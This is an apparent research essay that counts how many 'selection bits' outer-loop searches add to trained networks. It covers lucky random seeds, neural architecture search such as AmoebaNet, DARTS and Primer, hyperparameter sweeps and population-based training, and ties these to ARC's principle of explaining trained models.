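The Alignment Research Center considers a similar case in an appendix to *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a training algorithm draws random parameters repeatedly until it finds a particularly unlucky setting, whose average output is by chance far higher than its structure would suggest. In the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle, the explaining algorithm has access to the whole process, including the rejected draws, so it can detect that the chosen parameters are atypical. But it has no short proof of this, because confirming an unusual average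 means running the network on a large share of its possible inputs, whereas one calculation confirms the zeros in a hash. The explanation can only assert that the parameters are unlucky, and the estimating program has to rely on that assertion.

ARC is content with this for two reasons. First, the train-and-explain version already guarantees accurate estimates on average over the randomness of training, whether or not the estimator can verify what the explanation asserts. Second, the explanation in the example needs a true fact that has no short proof. ARC had earlier said that an explanation should describe only the structure of the parameters and leave out their randomness. It refines this rule because of the example. An explanation should still omit randomness that arose by accident, but it should record anything about the training process that made the randomness peculiar, so an otherwise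 mechanistic explanation can include a piece of search history.

ARC takes the same view of the version of the principle that requires only that an explanation exist, with no algorithm watching the training. If an explanation may include the fact that a brute-force search picked the worst parameters, ARC sees no objection to including the fact that an all-knowing oracle picked them, provided that somebody did choose them that way.

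Requiring explanations to be verifiable would increase the number of network runs the estimator needs from 1/ε² to |θ|/ε², where |θ| is the size of the parameters and ε is the tolerance. To see where the extra factor of |θ| comes from, suppose θ is 20 bits long, so it has about a million possible settings, and each setting assigns 0 or 1 at random to each of 10,000 inputs. A setting's average output then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005, but the highest average among the million settings is about 0.524.

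If an explanation is allowed to assert bad luck, it can give the estimator this figure. Without it, the estimator starts from 0.5 and, because it is mechanistic, corrects its answer only for inputs that it has examined. A sampler that tries 950 inputs has a typical error of 0.016, and the estimator must examine about 3,300 to do as well. The gap grows in proportion to |θ|, the length of θ, because the most extreme of 2^|θ| draws is roughly √(1.4|θ|) standard deviations from the mean, so the squared error that the estimator has to remove grows like |θ|. For a network with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the gap would be a factor of at least 175 billion, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

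A sceptic with the seed could also check the claim by rerunning the training and observing the rejected candidates. The sceptic wouldn't have to trust the explainer, but the rerun would take as much compute as the original search.

### Many small choices

A single round is a very inefficient way to collect selection bits. Suppose the outer loop keeps the best of N candidates, makes N variations of the winner, keeps the best of those, and continues for G rounds. Each round adds at most log₂ N bits, so G × N trials can yield up to G log₂ N bits. A single round would need N^G trials to reach the same limit, since log₂(N^G) = G log₂ N.

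| Rounds | Candidates per round | Trials | Most bits selection can add | Trials a single round would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 66 | 10^20 |
| 79 | 2 | 158 | 79 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,966 | 10^3000 |

In 158 trials, stepwise selection could in principle gain as many bits as the whole Bitcoin network gains from a block, but not on Bitcoin's own problem. Imagine a lock with 79 switches. If it clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, a thief can set the switches one at a time and needs at most 158 tries. If it clicks only when all 79 are right, the thief may have to try every combination. A hash is like the second lock, because any change to the input scrambles the whole output. An input whose hash has 40 zeros is therefore no better a starting point for finding one with 79 than any other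 input.

The bits accumulate only if the score reflects partial progress and variations keep most of the gains from earlier rounds. Estimates of the information gained by natural selection start from similar arithmetic.

The score must also measure something real. Hu and Tang studied loops in which small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the loop adopts the one with the highest score if it beats the current version. A choice among five options could add up to 2.3 bits. But after the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, as measured on 600 separate questions, and many of the apparent ones were luck. Hu and Tang show that if true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and measurement error varies with standard deviation e, the expected share of the winner's measured lead over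 its rivals that is real is

s² / (s² + e²).

With 16 test questions, the real share in their experiments was between 1% and 51%. The errors also build up when a loop reuses the same questions. In a preregistered follow-up study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 selection questions than on the separate ones. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of the information such a loop selects is about which questions happened to be on the test.

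### What the count leaves out

Selection bits measure only what the choices contribute, but the winner also contains features that didn't affect them. If a hardware device supplies truly random starting values, billions of random bits may go into a network, but picking the best of a million such networks adds only about 20 selection bits. In a stepwise search, every round adds more random variation, and a harmless accident in one winner can pass to all its descendants. The result can therefore need a very long description and look intricate even if selection had little to do with most of it. Like the dust on the scanned page, these accidents add to Kolmogorov complexity but not to sophistication.

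The count also ignores how much computation it takes to get the bits. In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth. It is roughly the time that an object's shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to produce the object. A record of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program contains the record and prints it at once.

To get a deep object, take each whole number from 1 to 1,000 and find the smallest number that can follow it so that the hash of the pair begins with 79 zeros. Each answer is about 79 bits long, so the list has about 79,000. A much shorter program can generate it by trying numbers in order, but this takes around 6 × 10^26 hashes, about a week's work for the entire Bitcoin network at its November 2026 rate. A program that stores the list can print it immediately, but is as long as the list. As far as anyone knows, no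 program is both short and fast. (A single answer would not be deep, since storing 79 bits takes less space than the code for the hash function.)

A good random seed also takes few bits to describe but a lot of computation to find. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same image classifier with 10,000 different seeds. Specifying the best seed takes 13.3 bits, but finding it took about 83 hours on a graphics processor.

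### Lucky seeds in real networks

Picard trained networks to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. Their average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range across seeds from 89.01% to 90.83%. The best was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 3.85 expected for the best of 10,000 normal draws. Training 500 seeds for longer raised the average to 90.70% but hardly narrowed the spread. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, he started from already trained networks and still found gaps of about half a point among 50 seeds, which he notes would be enough for publication at a selective conference.

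Picard's experiment can't establish his conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because he evaluated each network on only one test set, and a seed may simply suit that set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two possibilities. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths and divided the test images into two halves of 5,000. With the longest training, the average accuracy on the full test set was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the top network on the first half was not above average on the second.

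A network's success on one test image is almost independent of its success on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. The spread in scores is therefore nearly the same as if each network had tossed a weighted coin for every image.

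Jordan also estimated how much the networks differ in true quality, meaning their performance on an unlimited supply of new images. The last column below comes from applying Hu and Tang's formula to his figures, and is approximate because the formula assumes normal distributions. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

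| Training | Spread on the test (standard deviation, points) | Spread in true quality | Share of a lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

In the first row, the best of 60,000 seeds should beat the average by about 64 images out of 10,000, but only about three of those images reflect a better network. The rest are like the zeros in the hash. Somebody could trace how the network classifies each image, but the only explanation for its unusual total is that somebody tried 60,000 seeds and kept the best one. In the two cases where most of the lead survives, training was either very short or unstable. BERT-large can vary by more than 15 points between seeds, so choosing a good seed does produce a better network.

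Jordan found another exception when the test data differ from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the spread in true quality between seeds was 0.034 points on new photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Seeds can therefore produce real differences that an outer loop testing only on photographs can hardly detect.

More recent studies confirm that the value of a lucky seed depends on the task. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each resulting network on ten new sets of its images. The score, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images. Changing the training seed moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network, so by the same formula about nine-tenths of a lead measured on one set of images would remain on another. A lucky seed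 could reach a given score with up to half the computation of an unlucky one. But the ranking also depended on how the network was used. Eight of the 25 seeds moved at least five places when Dufour and colleagues tuned guidance, a setting that controls how closely the images follow the requested category.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested networks for which software can prove that small changes to certain inputs won't alter the answer. The correlation between seeds' scores on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from choosing among seeds for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Its experiments used 100 seeds for each design and kept the one with the lowest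 validation error. Compared with the middle-ranked seed, this cut the error measure on separate test data by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Another seed often did much better on the test data but did not have the lowest validation error.

Pretraining a language model is too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so the evidence comes from a handful of seeds per model. The largest collection, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, though a few runs were outliers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the prediction error of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across five runs. Changing just the starting parameters or just the order of the data produced nearly as much spread as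 changing both. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. Choosing the best of these three adds at most 1.6 selection bits and improves the score by a fraction of a point.

Individual benchmarks can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data in a fixed order. Results can also vary widely between seeds when a finished model is trained further. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation in accuracy of 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any data or training recipe change the study tested. With only three runs, this estimate is rough, and its 95% interval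 is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

If the spread is that large, a developer who compares two recipes with one run each may mostly be comparing two seeds, and may then credit the winning recipe with an improvement that was luck. Picard suspects that this happens across his field. Each time researchers adjust a model, they also try a new random draw, even if the adjustment does nothing. Major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about the number of seeds he tested, and reviewers are more likely to accept those with the best scores.

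## Automated search over network architectures

Neural architecture search is an outer loop in which a program varies a network's design, not just its random seed. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides this process into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program may propose, the search method picks the next one to try, and the evaluation method scores it. Scores often come from shortened training runs, because full runs take a lot of compute.

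*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern wave of these searches. Zoph and Le searched for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image, to classify CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs that Picard and Jordan used in their seed experiments. A separate neural network, the controller, generated each architecture one choice at a time. For each layer, it chose the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), their number (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers to take input from. Zoph and Le trained each proposed network for 50 passes through the data, then used reinforcement learning to make the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to high scores.

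The controller generated 12,800 architectures, and 800 graphics processors (GPUs) trained them, one network each at a time. The best one had an error of 3.65%, against 3.46% for the best human design in the comparison. The search took two weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), and 28 days according to another, *AutoML* (2019), so it used either about 11,000 or about 22,000 GPU-days.

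### How AmoebaNet evolved

Two years later, another Google team replaced the controller with a simpler method called regularised evolution. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) reused a search space in which people had already fixed most of the network. The network is a stack of repeated modules called cells, and the program designs only two kinds, a normal cell and a reduction cell that also shrinks the image. A cell starts with the outputs of the previous two cells and builds on them in five steps. Each step takes two of the results available so far, applies one of eight operations to each (such as a convolution, or no change) and adds them together. Later steps can use the sum. The cell's output combines all the results that no later step has used.

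The search goes like this:

1. Train 100 networks with random cells. These are the first population.
2. Draw 25 networks from the population at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture with one random change, which either swaps an operation for another or connects it to a different input. (Occasionally the copy has no change.)
4. Train the new network from scratch for 25 passes through CIFAR-10, measure its accuracy on held-out images and add it to the population.
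5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has trained 20,000 networks, then return the most accurate one in the whole history.

Step 5 is unusual because it removes the oldest network. The standard method removes the worst network in the sample, so a network that scored well by luck can stay in the population for the whole search and have many descendants. If the search always removes the oldest network, an architecture can persist only through its descendants, which train again from new starting values and so don't inherit the lucky score. Real and colleagues tested this idea in a toy search space where noisy scores were the only difficulty, and removing the oldest network worked better there.

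Each search ran on 450 GPUs for about a week, or about 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues then built larger versions of the best 20 architectures and trained them for 600 passes over the training data. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for the best architecture that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space. A version with 469 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

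### How many bits the search could add

The selection-bit bound from the previous section limits how much this search could have contributed. Choosing the best of 25 networks adds at most log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. A network stays in the population for 100 rounds, so the lineage of a network created at the end of the search includes at least 199 such choices. If parents were about 50 rounds old on average, the lineage includes about 400 choices, which together add at most about 1,850 bits. The final choice among 20,000 networks adds at most about 14 more bits.

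But an AmoebaNet architecture cannot hold that much information. Each cell has ten operations with eight options each, and the two inputs in each step come from 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 6 available results. The number of possible pairs of cells is therefore at most

(8¹⁰ × (2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6)²)² ≈ 2⁹⁸.

So 98 bits, or about 13 characters of plain text, are enough to specify any architecture in the space. The search must have used most of the 1,850 bits of possible selection for other things, such as rejecting harmful changes and choosing between networks that differed only by luck.

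The search may have contributed well below 98 bits, since many different cells could have done equally well. It probably contributed more than 14, because Real and colleagues also tried 20,000 random architectures, and the best of these were less accurate than the evolved ones. Everything else about AmoebaNet came from people or from the inner loop. People chose the eight operations, the five steps, the way the cells stack, the number of cells and filters, and the training recipe. They also ran a small search over the settings of the evolutionary search itself, trying five combinations of population and sample size and keeping the best.

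### Comparisons with random architectures

A few well-chosen bits could still account for most of a network's accuracy, so the better test is to replace the search method with random choice and keep everything else the same. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes two ways to do this. Random sampling picks one architecture from the search space, so its expected score is the average for the space. Random search tries many and keeps the best. A search method can beat random sampling just because some selection helps, so it has to beat random search to show that it is better than trying architectures at random.

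Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the space designed for DARTS, a leading method that chooses architectures by gradient descent. One task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The first version of their search gave every random architecture one pass through the data, then gave the best quarter four times as much training, and so on. This let it try over 300 architectures in two GPU-days. The second version used weight sharing, in which one large network contains every candidate. Each batch of data trained only the parts that one random candidate used. The search then scored 2,000 random candidates with the shared parameters and trained the best one from scratch. Li and Talwalkar repeated this whole procedure four times and kept the best of the four results.

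The table gives the results in perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. ENAS is an earlier method that combines a controller with weight sharing.

| How the architecture was chosen | Test perplexity | GPU-days of search |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 random architectures, from the DARTS developers | 59.4 | 2 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not fully reported |
| ENAS, architecture retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 | not fully reported |
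| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| The same, with new seeds | 56.5 | 1.25 |
| Best human design in the comparison | 54.4 | none |

Random search did as well as the specialised methods once it had a comparable budget. On CIFAR-10, the version with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. The repeat with new seeds changed the perplexity by a full point, more than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping, so the order of the leading methods may be mostly due to chance. None of the 12 recent conference papers that Li and Talwalkar checked provided enough code, seeds and documentation to reproduce its search exactly.

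Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues examined the search spaces of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO. According to *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019), they found that experts had engineered these spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture performed very well. They recommended random search with early stopping, averaged over several seeds, as the baseline.

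Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they took eight architectures from the search and eight at random from the same space, then trained both groups with the same recipe. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Switching eight random architectures from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate changed their accuracy by more than 3 points.

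They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst reached 96.18%. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, the average dropped by only 0.18 points. They conclude that the high accuracy probably comes from the structure of the cell, which people designed.

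Architecture still has some effect within this space. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 of the architectures with a second seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.12. By Hu and Tang's formula, about three-quarters of one random architecture's lead over another would remain after retraining. But most architectures in the space are within half a point of each other, so a search can improve accuracy very little.

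Search methods can still be useful. Real and colleagues found that evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search under identical conditions, and the survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) calls random search less efficient than methods that learn from earlier results. But the comparisons show that the search history often explains only a small part of a network's accuracy, much less than the human choices that set up the search.

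### Features that only the search explains

An outer loop can determine the structure of the selected network even when it adds little accuracy. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, found that DARTS, ENAS and similar methods tend to produce wide, shallow cells, in which many operations take the cell's inputs directly and few take another operation's output. These cells train quickly because their error changes smoothly with the parameters, which makes the gradients more accurate. But they do not necessarily generalise better than other cells in the same search space.

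The evaluation method therefore explains the shape. In a short trial, the candidates that learn fastest finish ahead, even if others would catch up in a full run. Mechanistic analysis can show how a wide cell works and why it learns quickly, but not why the developer ended up with it instead of a deeper cell that performs just as well. That depends on how long the trials were and what they measured.

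AmoebaNet may show the same preference. Real and colleagues found that the cells in their final populations sent more results directly to the output than random cells do, by three standard deviations. In their search space, a result goes directly to the output only if no later step uses it, so these cells are also likely to be shallow. When they trained more networks to check, accuracy rose with the number of direct connections. At least part of the explanation can be mechanistic in this case.

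DARTS builds one large search network in which every connection carries all the candidate operations, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Gradient descent adjusts these weights along with the ordinary parameters, and at the end DARTS keeps only the strongest operations. One candidate is the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. DARTS often selects so many skip connections that the final network does very little computation and performs badly. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) reports that DARTS with a deep search network chose up to 16 skip connections out of 16 operations. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found that test error rose with the proportion of skip connections across five runs of DARTS.

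These skip connections make the finished network worse, so their contribution to it cannot explain why the search selects them. Researchers agree that something in the search rewards them but disagree about what. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela et al., 2019) connects the collapse to sharpness, meaning how strongly the validation error curves as the operation weights change. The paper measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness plausibly matters because DARTS makes a large, sudden change to the weights when it discards all but the strongest operations. Stopping the search as sharpness starts to climb gives better architectures. However, *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports searches in which sharpness grew but the resulting architectures still matched or outperformed those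 from regularised methods.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, suspect that skip connections have an unfair advantage during the search. Skip connections make a deep network easier to train, because they let gradients bypass operations that have not learned anything yet. They can gain weight for this reason even if the final network would benefit more from the operations they bypass. Chu and colleagues therefore add a separate skip connection that provides the same help, so that the candidate skip connection's weight reflects its other benefits.

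Both explanations are about the search network, which DARTS discards when the search ends. Someone with only the final architecture and its trained parameters could not test either explanation.

### A feature that works without its history

The Primer search also shows that a feature's history can stop being necessary to explain it. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) looked for a more efficient transformer by evolving programs made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, a very different search space from that of DARTS. In this space, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's were too numerically unstable to train for more than five minutes. The search therefore started from copies of the transformer, so most of the human knowledge came from the starting point rather than from restrictions on the search space.

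So and colleagues used regularised evolution to try about 25,000 programs. Each ran for about 1.1 hours on average on one Google TPU chip, or around 28,000 chip-hours in total. On the task used in the search, the best program needed less than half the computation of the original transformer to reach the same quality.

They then tested the winner's changes separately. The most useful was squaring the output of the ReLU activation, so that an input of 3 gives 9 and negative inputs still give 0. When So and colleagues added only this change to a different type of network, the Synthesizer, the compute needed to train it fell by half. They partly explain the benefit by noting that squared ReLU is a special case of a known type of layer, which applies a ReLU to one weighted sum of its input and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. If both sums use the same weights, the result is a squared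 ReLU. Nvidia's Nemotron-H language models now use squared ReLU, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). No one has yet explained exactly why it helps so much, but anyone can investigate this without the records of 25,000 programs.

Other parts of Primer make sense only as products of the search. The winning program multiplies its internal values by −1.12, which has no meaningful effect on quality. Presumably a random change introduced this step and later programs inherited it because it did no harm. The program also reuses some parameters for two different purposes in its attention layers, which usually makes performance worse. Its feed-forward layers are also much wider relative to the rest of the network. This helps a lot at around 35 million parameters but less in larger models, and a good explanation for the change is that the models in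 the search were about that size.

### Searching inside trained language models

Training thousands of candidates from scratch is impractical for large language models. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, avoid this with PostNAS, which starts from a trained language model. It freezes the feed-forward layers and searches only over the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text.

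In ordinary full attention, the model stores data about every earlier word-piece and rereads all of it each time it produces a new one. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which is much faster on long texts but tends to be less accurate. PostNAS is a method for finding the few layers where full attention improves accuracy enough to justify the slower speed. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gu and colleagues added a linear path beside the full attention in every layer. They trained the combined network to imitate the original, switching between paths at random during training, and then searched for the best layers in which to keep full attention. Next they compared six existing types of linear attention, designed an improved type and tried nine sets of dimensions for it.

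The resulting 2-billion-parameter model keeps full attention in only two of its 28 layers, 15 and 20. Layers 21 and 22 use attention over a limited window of preceding tokens, and the rest use linear attention. Specifying these four layers takes at most 17 bits. The choices of attention type and dimensions add at most 6 more, so the automated part of the search contributed no more than 23 bits.

On texts of 64,000 word-pieces, the model generates output 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and it scores slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions (39.0% against 37.8%). The scores don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the new model also trained on another 400 billion word-pieces, including extra mathematics and code. The new model is faster because it has less stored data to read. Qwen3 stores eight groups of data in each of 28 layers, while the new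 model's two full-attention layers store two each, which is 1/56 as much data. On the longest texts, the new model was 53.6 times as fast.

The choice of layers 15 and 20 is harder to explain without the original model's history. In the search, different tasks depended on different layers. Only two were critical for MMLU, an easier set of exam questions, and two or three for retrieving facts from a text. This is useful evidence about how the original model works, but those layers matter because of what Qwen2.5's own training put in them. Gu and colleagues accept that their architectures may not be the best ones for training from scratch. The layers' general depth may be less accidental. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compared hand-chosen positions in models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that attention worked better in the middle or later layers than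 near the start.

The outer loop needs much less compute when it starts from a trained model. *DASH* (2026) presents a search over hybrid attention that takes minutes on a single GPU. But the surviving lineage then includes the original model's whole training run, which creates the problem for ARC's plan that Matolcsi raised about old base models.

Nvidia has also applied architecture search to larger models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), it combined a search with compression to reduce a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion. But most developers of models with mixed attention still choose the layout by hand. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) lists four recent models, including Kimi Linear and Qwen3.8-Next, that use full attention in every fourth layer. Comparing layouts properly would take a full pretraining run for each, so these developers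 leave most of the alternatives untested.

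## Hyperparameter sweeps and model selection in language-model development

The cost of a full pretraining run restricts every other choice in a large language model as well. A developer who can afford only one run at full size cannot use it to compare 20 learning rates, so most of the outer loop takes place on much smaller models. A typical project goes roughly like this:

1. Train many small models with different learning rates and batch sizes (how much text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters).
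2. Fit a formula to the best settings at each size, and use it to predict good settings for the large model.
3. Train more small models on different data mixtures, for example with more code or less web text, and compare their scores.
4. Carry out the large run and save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.
5. Give a good checkpoint further training in several different ways, and release the version with the best results across a range of tests.

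Throughout development, researchers also make changes because a chart looks odd or an idea worked for a colleague. This is the "grad student descent" that Christiano mentions. It seldom leaves a record that anyone could later read as a single search.

### Thousands of runs to choose two numbers

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch, mainly to find rules for setting the learning rate and batch size. The runs took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and processed about 100 trillion tokens. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they tried a grid of learning rates from about 0.0007 to 0.0078 and batch sizes from about 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The grid for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens took 120 runs.

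The best settings followed a simple pattern. If N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and D is the number of word-pieces, then

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571.

For the 1-billion-parameter model, this gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million word-pieces. Li and colleagues had kept this case out of the fit so that they could test the rule on it. The predicted settings came within 0.09% of the lowest prediction error in the grid, while four earlier rules missed it by 0.37% to 0.95%. The error changes very little near the best settings, so even the worst of these rules cost less than 1%. (Settings far outside the range can still ruin a run.)

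The rule has five constants, and writing them down to the precision above takes about 50 bits. A developer who adopts it benefits from thousands of runs without doing any of them. The developer's own records would show only one learning rate, even though it came from a very large search.

Li and colleagues say that their findings come from data and have not yet been derived from first principles. For now, the best available explanation for these particular constants is the historical one, that these settings did best in the comparisons. Theory may yet supply a better explanation, since a method called μP already derives how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider. However, μP gives no guidance on batch size or the amount of data.

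Li and colleagues also tested the rule on other data mixtures. They added Chinese text to the English, then raised the share of code to 32% and to 57%, and each time the predicted settings gave an error within 0.25% of the best. If this holds generally, a developer can choose the settings and the mixture separately. Searching 64 combinations of settings and 20 mixtures would then take 84 runs instead of 1,280.

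### Experiments that nobody publishes

Even papers that report how much compute they used leave out part of the search history. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) tuned learning rates and batch sizes on small models and used μP to transfer them to larger ones. Its language-model experiments took roughly 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, including an allowance for debugging and repeated runs. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) needed over 450 runs, on models of up to a billion parameters, to fit one formula. Its GPU-hour total is a theoretical calculation plus an estimate for other experiments. Such totals show that more runs took place, but not what those runs tried or which decisions they changed.

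Companies publish much less, but their spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds figures for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

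| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

These shares are upper limits on the outer loop's cost, because the other spending also covers synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. The OpenAI figure rests on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and on Epoch's guess that the company spread its research costs over two years. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose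 training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Companies rarely disclose this split, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's has changed since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in total for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Based on the 2024 figures, the explainer's allowance in ARC's train-and-explain version could differ by up to a factor of ten, depending on which search counts as training.

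One company's search can also shape another company's models. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models. They cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. If MiniMax trained on those exchanges, some of the search that shaped its models took place at Anthropic, and nobody could reconstruct that part from MiniMax's records.

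### When the outer loop acts during training

In an ordinary sweep, the outer loop changes nothing inside a run and only compares the results afterwards. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two loops. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Start a population of networks with different random parameters and different settings.
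2. Train each by gradient descent for a while, using its own settings.
3. Score every network on the measure that matters to the developer, which may differ from the error that gradient descent reduces.
4. If a network ranks in the bottom 20%, replace its parameters and settings with those of a network picked at random from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
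6. Return to step 2 until the training budget runs out, then keep the network with the best score.

Suppose network 7 is doing badly at a learning rate of 0.004 and copies the parameters of network 3, which has a learning rate of 0.001. Network 7 might then continue training at 0.0012. If it later does well, other networks copy it. The final parameters can come from several successive networks, each trained with different settings, so someone who looked only at network 7's original settings would get its training history wrong.

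Jaderberg and colleagues drew the complete family trees for an image generator and a game-playing agent. In both, every network left at the end descended from a single starting network. Several other families lasted a long time before dying out, and none of their parameters are in the final networks.

The method usually beat a random search with the same number of networks. With 40 networks learning to act in three-dimensional environments, it raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. On one maze task with 20 networks, it reached 96% of human performance when it copied both parameters and settings, 74% when it copied only parameters, and about 82% when it copied only settings. Random search also reached 82%.

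For machine translation, the surviving lineage arrived at a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had tuned by hand. The learning rate started low, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then decayed. The rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back to where it started, then slowly climbed again. Jaderberg and colleagues say that people would not normally consider such a schedule. In a separate test with the agents, training with the search's final settings from the start did worse than letting the settings change. A list of the final settings would therefore miss part of what made the training work.

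The translation experiment trained 32 networks for 400,000 steps each. Every 2,000 steps, the method compared each network with another picked at random and copied the other if it was clearly better. A choice between two candidates adds at most one bit of selection, so the 200 comparisons and the final choice among 32 networks add at most 205 bits. The whole population trained for 12.8 million steps, but only 400,000 of them are in the final network's lineage.

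ARC's explainer could keep up with such a search if the method copied the explanation along with the parameters, but the developer would have to run an explainer for all 32 networks.

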